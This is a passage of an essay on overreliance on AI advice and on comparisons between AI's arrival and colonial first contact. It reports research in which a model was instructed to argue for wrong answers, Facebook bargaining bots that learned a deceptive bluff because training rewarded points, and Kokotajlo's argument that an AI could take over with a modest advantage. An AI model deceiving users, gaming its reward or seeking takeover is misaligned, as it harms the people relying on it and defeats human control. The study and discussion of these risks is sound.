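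*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists opacity among the reasons people avoid algorithms, even ones that make better decisions. But opacity alone is not enough to put people off. Most people who use Google Maps don't know how it works, though they can tell within the hour whether it got them to their destination.

### Arguing with a language model

In those experiments the advice was a number or a ranking. A language model can also argue for its answer, which might help people judge the advice or might persuade them to accept a wrong answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with psychology students. Each student answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, and got about half right. The student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5,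 for up to five minutes each. Unknown to the students, the researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. The first four conversations established the model's track record, and the fifth tested whether the student would still follow its advice.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Their confidence in that answer averaged 95%. On this question, the model always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, and others had not. Another group had no conversations and read only a one-line hint with the model's answer.

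| Share who switched to the wrong answer | After four right answers from the model | After four wrong answers from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, students learned the correct answers | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, students did not learn them | 19% | 16% |

When students learned the correct answers, they followed a model with a good record far more than one with a bad record. Otherwise, the record made no significant difference, so students had not recognized the bad model from its false arguments over four conversations.

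A good record can also mislead people about a particular answer, as the 67% shows. The students' mistake was understandable, because the study was designed so that each of them was confident and wrong about two of the first four questions, while the model was right about all four. They had learned to trust the model over themselves just before it changed.

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the students had felt unsure about.

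| Share who adopted the model's answer | After four right answers | After two right and two wrong | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Students did not learn them | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Students' trust in the model started high and fell only when they found out about errors. Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to defer to the model once it had proved itself. The pattern resembles what happened with the statistical model in 2015, but many of these students kept deferring. Even after seeing the model give four wrong answers out of four, 61% adopted its next answer, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance.

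The students had some ability to judge the arguments. The first conversation, before the model had any record, was always about a question they had felt confident about. In the first two experiments combined, they came round to the model's view in that conversation 84% of the time when it was true and 57% of the time when it was false. On the questions they felt unsure about, they accepted false answers as readily as true ones. People are apparently best at judging advice when they already know something about the subject, which is when they need advice least.

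The students were also poor at working out why the model was wrong. Those who had seen it fail every time thought it about equally likely that it was making accidental errors (5.7 out of 7) and that it had been instructed to mislead (5.9). The cause matters for predicting the next answer, because a model that makes mistakes about probability may still be reliable on history, while one instructed to mislead may be unreliable on every subject.

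In a fourth experiment, students adopted a language model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less fluently, so the difference need not mean that the students preferred a machine.

Few companies tell a chatbot to argue for falsehoods, so these figures don't estimate how often chatbots mislead people in daily life. The experiments are better evidence about whether people can adjust their trust without feedback. After four conversations without it, students relied as much on an adviser that had always been wrong as on one that had always been right, and people get no feedback on many real questions either.

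### Confident wording and explanations

A user who never finds out which answers were wrong can still notice how sure a program sounds. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how well this indicates accuracy. They prompted three models to answer thousands of exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and to say in words how certain they were. When GPT-4o expressed near-total certainty, it was wrong 15% of the time overall (11% in English and 18% in Mandarin). Two Llama models were wrong 39% and 49% of the time when they sounded certain, and were about as accurate when they hedged, so how sure they sounded would not have helped a reader decide which answers to trust.

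In one study, bilingual people read difficult geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. They often relied on confident openings in every language and tended to rely less on hedged ones. Hedging had less effect in Japanese than in English, even on the same person, so GPT-4o's more frequent hedging in Japanese did not make readers safer.

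People could judge only by the opening words, which probably exaggerated the effect of wording. The models also date from 2024. But Rathi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people rely even more on plain answers that mention neither doubt nor certainty, and models usually answer that way unless asked not to.

Explanations do not always protect people from trusting a wrong answer, even though readers can check the reasoning. *The Decision to Verify* cites an experiment in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was wrong. In another study, some users said they found a chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". A contradiction does make people wary, as in the experiment with the fictional model Theta, but a well-written false explanation may not contain any.

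*The Decision to Verify* notes that people do about as well on average with a language model as with web search. This average can hide overreliance, because a chatbot may help people on the questions it gets right and hurt them on the ones it gets wrong, and these effects can cancel out.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared about 200 people in three groups who took advice from an AI system. One group read explanations of its verdicts, one read explanations of its uncertainty, and one read none. The groups were about equally confident in their decisions and gave similar ratings of how much they relied on the system. People were slightly more confident when the system was highly certain than when it was not (about 5.9 and 5.6 out of 7). Their confidence differed even less between correct and incorrect advice (about 5.8 and 5.7). These are people's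 own ratings, so the explanations could have changed what they did without changing how sure they felt.

Overreliance on AI causes harm outside the laboratory, though nobody has a good estimate of how often. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used three language models to classify short descriptions of 1,339 cases in the AI Incident Database. All three models labelled 147 of the cases, or 11%, as involving overreliance. A database of incidents can't show how many people rely too much on AI without anything going wrong. It probably also misses most underreliance, because the news seldom covers people ignoring good advice.

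### Credit for a system that does nothing

Experiments with sham AI separate trust from performance, because the system has no performance to judge. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 238 people received made-up predictions about their own behaviour, supposedly based on AI, astrology or personality. Participants found the AI predictions highly believable. They tended to believe them more if they also believed the astrological predictions more, believed in the paranormal or had a positive attitude to AI.

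The researchers call this "rational superstition", an unfounded faith in something because it seems scientific. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) adds that AI, unlike astrology, has a large body of real science behind it, which makes the faith easier to hold. The correlation between the two beliefs could also arise because some people give generous ratings to everything.

A sham system can also change how well people think they are doing. Participants in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) solved word puzzles. The researchers falsely told some of them that an AI system would watch them through their webcams and choose puzzles of the right difficulty. These participants rated their performance higher than those who had heard nothing about an adaptive system, but their error rate was not significantly different.

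In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people responded faster and did better when they thought an AI system was helping them, even after the researchers had told them to expect poor results from it. The system was fake, so they would have been wrong to credit it with the improvement. Perhaps they tried harder or hesitated less.

These effects make it hard to judge an AI tool by how helpful it feels. If a firm gives half its staff an assistant and they work faster, it has not shown that the assistant's output helped them. To find out, it would also need a group with a sham assistant, like the placebo group in a drug trial. Someone who uses a chatbot for her own work has no such comparison, so she could easily wrongly credit it for a good day.

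### Worry and use in the polls

In 2026, many Americans said they were worried about AI, and many said they used it. About half of adults (49%) used chatbots in February, up from a third in 2024, and about a quarter used them every day, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In the same survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. Adults under 30 stood out for their use of AI but were also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting it to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

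Other polls also found widespread unease about AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, October 2026). In an Ipsos poll cited in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 63% of American adults said that products and services using AI made them nervous.

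*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University survey conducted in March, found that 51% of adults had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. So at least 30% of adults had used AI for research without thinking they could usually trust it.

It may be consistent to worry about AI and still use it. About eight in ten people in the Associated Press poll thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Someone can fear for her job and still reasonably expect a chatbot to fix her spreadsheet. The 49% who told Quinnipiac they trust AI only some of the time may also be using it sensibly, following it on some tasks and checking it on others.

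Answers about medicine are just as hard to interpret. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted both to read their scans, 14% wanted only the human and 3% only the AI. Wanting both may not be a sign of distrust, as another of the university's computer scientists took it to be, because a human who makes different mistakes from the AI can catch some of its mistakes, even if she makes more of them. Whether she improves the result depends on who decides when the two disagree.

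Small changes in wording affect how much trust a poll finds. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that half of American adults trusted information from AI, more than twice Quinnipiac's figure. Only 5% of adults had "a lot" of trust, and 45% had "some". Quinnipiac's figure would have been 70% if it had counted everyone who trusted AI at least some of the time.

NORC also found that 80% of people who used AI every day in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in it, compared with 20% of those who had never used it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but people who already trusted AI may have used it more. The link between using ChatGPT and thinking it conscious is ambiguous in the same way. Under either explanation, users may trust AI more without knowing which of its answers deserve trust.

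A general question about trust cannot show that either. If a pollster asked the student how often she could trust her program, she could truthfully say "most of the time", because it answers 75% of her questions correctly. Her answer could be the same whether she followed it everywhere and made 50 errors or followed it only in history and made 35. Jones and colleagues found the same gap between opinion and behaviour in their experiments. Even without feedback, students thought the model that was always wrong made mistakes more often than the one that was always right, rating them 4.0 and 3.0 out of 7, but on the last question they followed both about 90% of the time. A pollster would learn more about reliance by showing people ten answers, half of them wrong, and recording which ones they accepted.

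## How far first contact resembles the arrival of AI

Writers on AI often compare its arrival with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote the book *Genesis* with Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie. According to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025), they begin one chapter with the conquistadors and ask whether AI might conquer us too. They include the story that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods, though the evidence for it is poor.

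Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses the same conquest but rejects the story about gods. He argues that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a large region. Cortés landed with about 500 men, and in the final assault on Tenochtitlan he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, guesses that diplomacy and experience from earlier conquests mattered in addition to weapons. He thinks an AI with a similar advantage could take over without god-like technology.

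Kokotajlo's argument is about power and could be right even if everyone understood AI perfectly. It doesn't help predict what people will believe about a chatbot they don't understand, or how they will use it. Those predictions require first contact to resemble the arrival of AI in other ways.

### Speed and supply

Highlanders in New Guinea met steel, guns and aircraft within a few years. AI has also advanced quickly, even for experts. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge leads a group that studies how people find proofs, to teach computers to do the same. Gowers (2026) admits in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that language models learned to prove interesting theorems without the group's insights, and sooner than he expected. Wertheim (2026) reports in *Who says ‘we’ white man?* that an Anthropic researcher working with the company's model Claude has announced a solution to the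 Riemann hypothesis, which she calls "math's most revered problem".

But neither steel nor AI arrived in a wholly unfamiliar way. Steel reached most of the Siane through their neighbours before they had much to do with Europeans, and chatbot users already knew computers, search engines and films about robots. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to writing, print and markets. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, whose letters the model learned from. That is very different from meeting strangers from an unknown society. However, the paper also compares the models to library catalogues, which, unlike AI models, have never solved an open problem in mathematics.

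Like chatbot users today, New Guinea highlanders had no shared explanation for what they encountered. In the Goroka Valley, some people took the prospectors for men from the sky and others took them for dead relatives. Chatbot users disagree about whether a program looks up its answers, but they can read a correct outline of how developers train a model. A man in Goroka in 1930 could not ask the prospectors how a lantern worked, because they had no common language.

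Dependence on suppliers varies with the technology. A steel axe keeps cutting for years after the trader leaves, but the Mexica could not use the cannon they captured because they lacked ammunition and skill. Most chatbots are more like the cannon, because they run on a company's computers and the company can change or withdraw them. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy running, but very few people could train a replacement.

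AI companies also depend on the public in a way that axe makers never depended on the Yir Yoront, because the companies need people's writing to train their models. Farrell and colleagues expect a conflict between writers, who want their work to reach readers cheaply, and the companies that distribute information, which want to get that work cheaply. When only a few companies own the models, those companies may keep most of the benefit.

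### Who sets the terms

Lobo, in *The Silicon Conquistadors*, thinks people today are as vulnerable to AI as the Aztecs and the Māori were on the eve of contact. But he says the cases differ because people today can pause AI. He models this pause on an order the king of Spain gave around 1550 to halt conquest in the Americas until his subjects could be sure their reasons were moral.

In that example, only the conquerors had the power to pause. Something similar may be true of AI. A government with AI companies on its territory could order them to stop training new models. A user in a country without such companies can stop using a chatbot but cannot stop companies elsewhere from building new ones.

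Wertheim's title comes from a 1950s television Western in which hostile "natives" surround the Lone Ranger and his companion Tonto. The Ranger says that "we" are in trouble, and Tonto asks whom he means. Wertheim asks the same question of people who speak of aligning AI with human values, and she calls alignment a new colonialism. One of her examples is a US State Department-led consortium that plans to start with an enormous data centre in the Philippines.

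AI is a product of its users' own society mainly in the few countries that build it. Like the highlanders, people in those countries did not choose the terms on which the technology arrived, but they can vote, sue or switch to a competitor. Highlanders could refuse to trade or try to drive a patrol away, and some who tried were shot.

Such violence is the largest difference between first contact and the arrival of AI. The Ankave ran from patrols that had killed and raped people, and the crowd at Mount Hagen was terrified because bullets had just killed three men, so their fear is weak evidence of how people react to a device they can't explain. The peaceful trade in steel among the Siane is probably a better guide than the first meetings with armed patrols to how people will take to AI.

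### Testing a stranger and testing a chatbot

The Seigu man who spied on the prospectors' latrine had found a good test of whether they were human, because strangers with human bodies could not hide them for long. Conversation is a much weaker test of whether a chatbot has anything like a human mind, because a model that has learned from human writing will sound human whether or not it has one.

Europeans also made judgements about the people they met. *Language at the Limits of the Human* (Handman, 2023) describes how Lutheran missionaries in New Guinea thought Pidgin, the language of plantation labourers, was useful for giving orders but unfit for preaching. They began to change their minds when colonists discovered that labourers were using hidden ways of speaking Pidgin to deceive their employers. In Handman's reading, the missionaries took this deception as a sign that the labourers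 had an inner life and so could become Christians.

She compares this with a scare about two chatbots in 2017. Researchers at Facebook had trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls, each worth a different number of points to each bot. A bot that got no points for hats could bargain for them anyway, then "give them up" in return for a book. The bots learned this trick because the training rewarded them for points. Two of them also began producing strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers adjusted the experiment because they wanted bots that could talk to customers, but news sites reported that engineers had panicked and shut down a secret language.

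The missionaries and the reporters both treated deception as a sign of a hidden self. The missionaries were right that the labourers had inner lives, which racism had kept them from seeing sooner. The reporters had much weaker grounds, since the game's scoring is enough to explain the bluff.

Unlike an axe, a chatbot can also answer questions about itself. The nearest parallel in the contact record is a stranger who describes his own powers, as d'Albertis did when he took credit for a thunderstorm. He meant to mislead, but a chatbot can give a false account of itself without anyone intending it. It produces that account as it does any other answer, from patterns in its training text and any instructions the company has added. It may correctly give the name the company supplied, then say it will remember a conversation that the product does not store. The user can test that claim by telling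 it a number and asking for the number in a new conversation, but she has no such test for its account of how it reached an answer.

### When the makers cannot explain it

Weber's streetcar passenger and the people of Edward River both assumed that somebody could explain the technology, and for streetcars and bridges they were right. That assumption is less safe for AI. Lobo quotes Judd Rosenblatt, head of the AI company AE Studio, as saying of himself and other AI engineers, "we have no idea how AI actually works".

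Rosenblatt exaggerates, because developers know how they trained a model and can read every weight. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* points out that some of a model's internal categories may not match any human concept.

According to a Publishers Weekly review of *Genesis*, Schmidt and his co-authors fear that this could "catalyze a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". The ethnographic record gives little support for calling such acceptance premodern. Highlanders spied on the strangers to find out what they were, and the Azande asked their poison oracle each question twice, reversing the terms the second time. They did accept authority they had no independent way to check, but so does a patient who takes her doctor's advice.

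People benefit when someone understands a technology, even if they never hear the explanation themselves. An engineer who understands a bridge can calculate what load it will bear before anyone drives across it. If nobody understands a system that well, its makers know how it performed in the cases they tested and have to guess about the rest. A long record of use can partly make up for the missing explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and they could rely on their experience because the drug stayed the same.

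A Siane man could spend years getting to know a steel axe, but a company may replace a chatbot's model within months, and the new model may fail on tasks that the old one did well. The user has to start checking again after each major update, and without an explanation, she can't tell how much of what she learned about the old model applies to the new one.

Some people in the field now call AI "alien", including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has described advanced AI as an "alien mind". *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several things this could mean. An AI may have abilities that people lack. It may have ideas that scientists would have been unlikely to reach but can understand once somebody states them. Or it may think in distinctions that people don't have, like the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*. People can learn to explain the second kind of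 idea themselves, but perhaps not the third. Mathematics is a good place to look for the difference, because a proof is written out in full.

### Proofs that nobody has grasped

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the subject, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists' declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026), accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

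According to the declaration, mathematicians in the past usually needed a new idea to solve a famous problem. Others then discussed and simplified that idea, sometimes for decades, until students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies now often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. The signatories fear that ideas from AI will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to do this work.

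A person or a computer can check a proof without grasping why the result is true. A simple example is the rule that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*²:

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2*n* − 1) = *n*²

1. The rule holds for *n* = 1, because 1 = 1².
2. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)².
3. So if the rule holds for any number, it also holds for the next, and therefore for all of them.

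A proof-checking program can confirm each step of a proof by applying fixed rules to the symbols. A person who draws *n*² dots in a square can also see that making the next larger square takes an L-shaped border of 2*n* + 1 dots. Both reach a correct result, but the person may go on to wonder what happens with cubes.

When Gowers was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the claim that two cubes never add up to another cube. He worked out the differences between successive cubes, which begin 7, 19, 37, 61, and then the differences between those, which go up by six each time. He did not find a proof, but when a teacher later covered the topic, he understood it much better than he would have otherwise. If a program had given him the proof, he might never have discovered the pattern.

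Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, tells this story to support the declaration's point about learning, and he agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. But he argues that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, want to understand so that they can solve problems. He did not sign the declaration because he did not want to tell the second group that their attitude was wrong. Whether solving problems is "only" a proxy therefore depends partly on what a mathematician wants from the subject.

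Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind responds differently in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), arguing that mathematicians already accept results that no one person can fully absorb. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages written over decades. Nguyen expects that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, and does not think this is necessarily a flaw.

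His example shows knowledge spread among many people, like the knowledge behind a smartphone. Each part of the classification had an author who presumably understood it. But when an AI produces a proof, there may at first be nobody who understands any part of it. People can still study the proof, and if they come to understand it, its ideas were alien only in the milder sense that nobody had thought of them before. The declaration criticizes companies for leaving this work to others and giving them little time for it.

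Mathematicians used to get both an assurance that a result was right and an explanation of why from whoever proved it. A proof checker can now provide much of the assurance without the explanation, though someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Hardly any other field has such a checker. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to move her pension cannot verify its advice this way, so she may have neither an assurance that the advice is right nor an explanation of why it is.

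### The objection to the comparison

Comparing chatbot users with New Guineans or the Mexica can turn colonized peoples into symbols of ignorance, an image that still appeals to some people. In *Dramas of otherness*, Stasch describes "first contact" tourism among the Korowai of Indonesian Papua. The tourists idolize the Korowai as "Stone Age" people living outside the world economy, while the Korowai idolize the tourists as people with unlimited access to goods.

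Even a sympathetic comparison can have this problem. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) writes that people who say "please" to a chatbot to get better answers are doing what Melanesian "cargo cult" islanders did. She defends the islanders' logic on the grounds that they had seen soldiers talk into radios before planes landed and had no way of knowing that the radios did not summon the goods. She also says that anthropologists developed their most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial rule.

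Schmer-Galunder tells the popular version of the story, in which islanders built bamboo control towers after the American planes left. In this version, the islanders were reasonable people who were wrong about radios. It leaves out that many of them were also protesting against colonial rule.

A better reply to the objection is that people reasoned well from little evidence during contact. Highlanders inferred from gifts of shells that the givers were human, and the Mexica learned to paddle in zigzags so that Spanish gunners could not aim. People also made serious mistakes, such as blaming dysentery on sorcery, but so did newcomers such as Francis Drake, who was certain that the Miwok took his men for gods. A comparison that includes both sides' mistakes does not treat only one side as ignorant.

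This reply addresses the charge that the comparison insults Indigenous people's intelligence, but not the complaint that they appear only as an illustration in somebody else's argument. Indigenous people also use AI and have views about it. An essay from the Stanford Humanities Center reports that Professor Rangi Matamua asked, in a discussion that covered Māori data and Māori AI, whether AI was "the new colonizer for Indigenous peoples". He treats colonization as a possible effect of AI on Indigenous peoples, whereas Lobo uses it as an image of what AI might do to everyone.

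In October 2026 two members of the Kogui, who live in the Sierra Nevada de Santa Marta in Colombia, addressed the people who are building AI. In *An Urgent Message on Artificial Intelligence from the Kogui People* (Campbell, 2026), they say that they are concerned but do not come in opposition, and that "we believe we have something to contribute". They explain that everything exists in a living thought, which they call Aluna, before it takes form as matter. Their words were translated twice and edited, so it is hard to tell how closely the English follows what they said. Still, the message is the Kogui's own statement about AI, whereas most records of first contact are statements about Indigenous people by outsiders.
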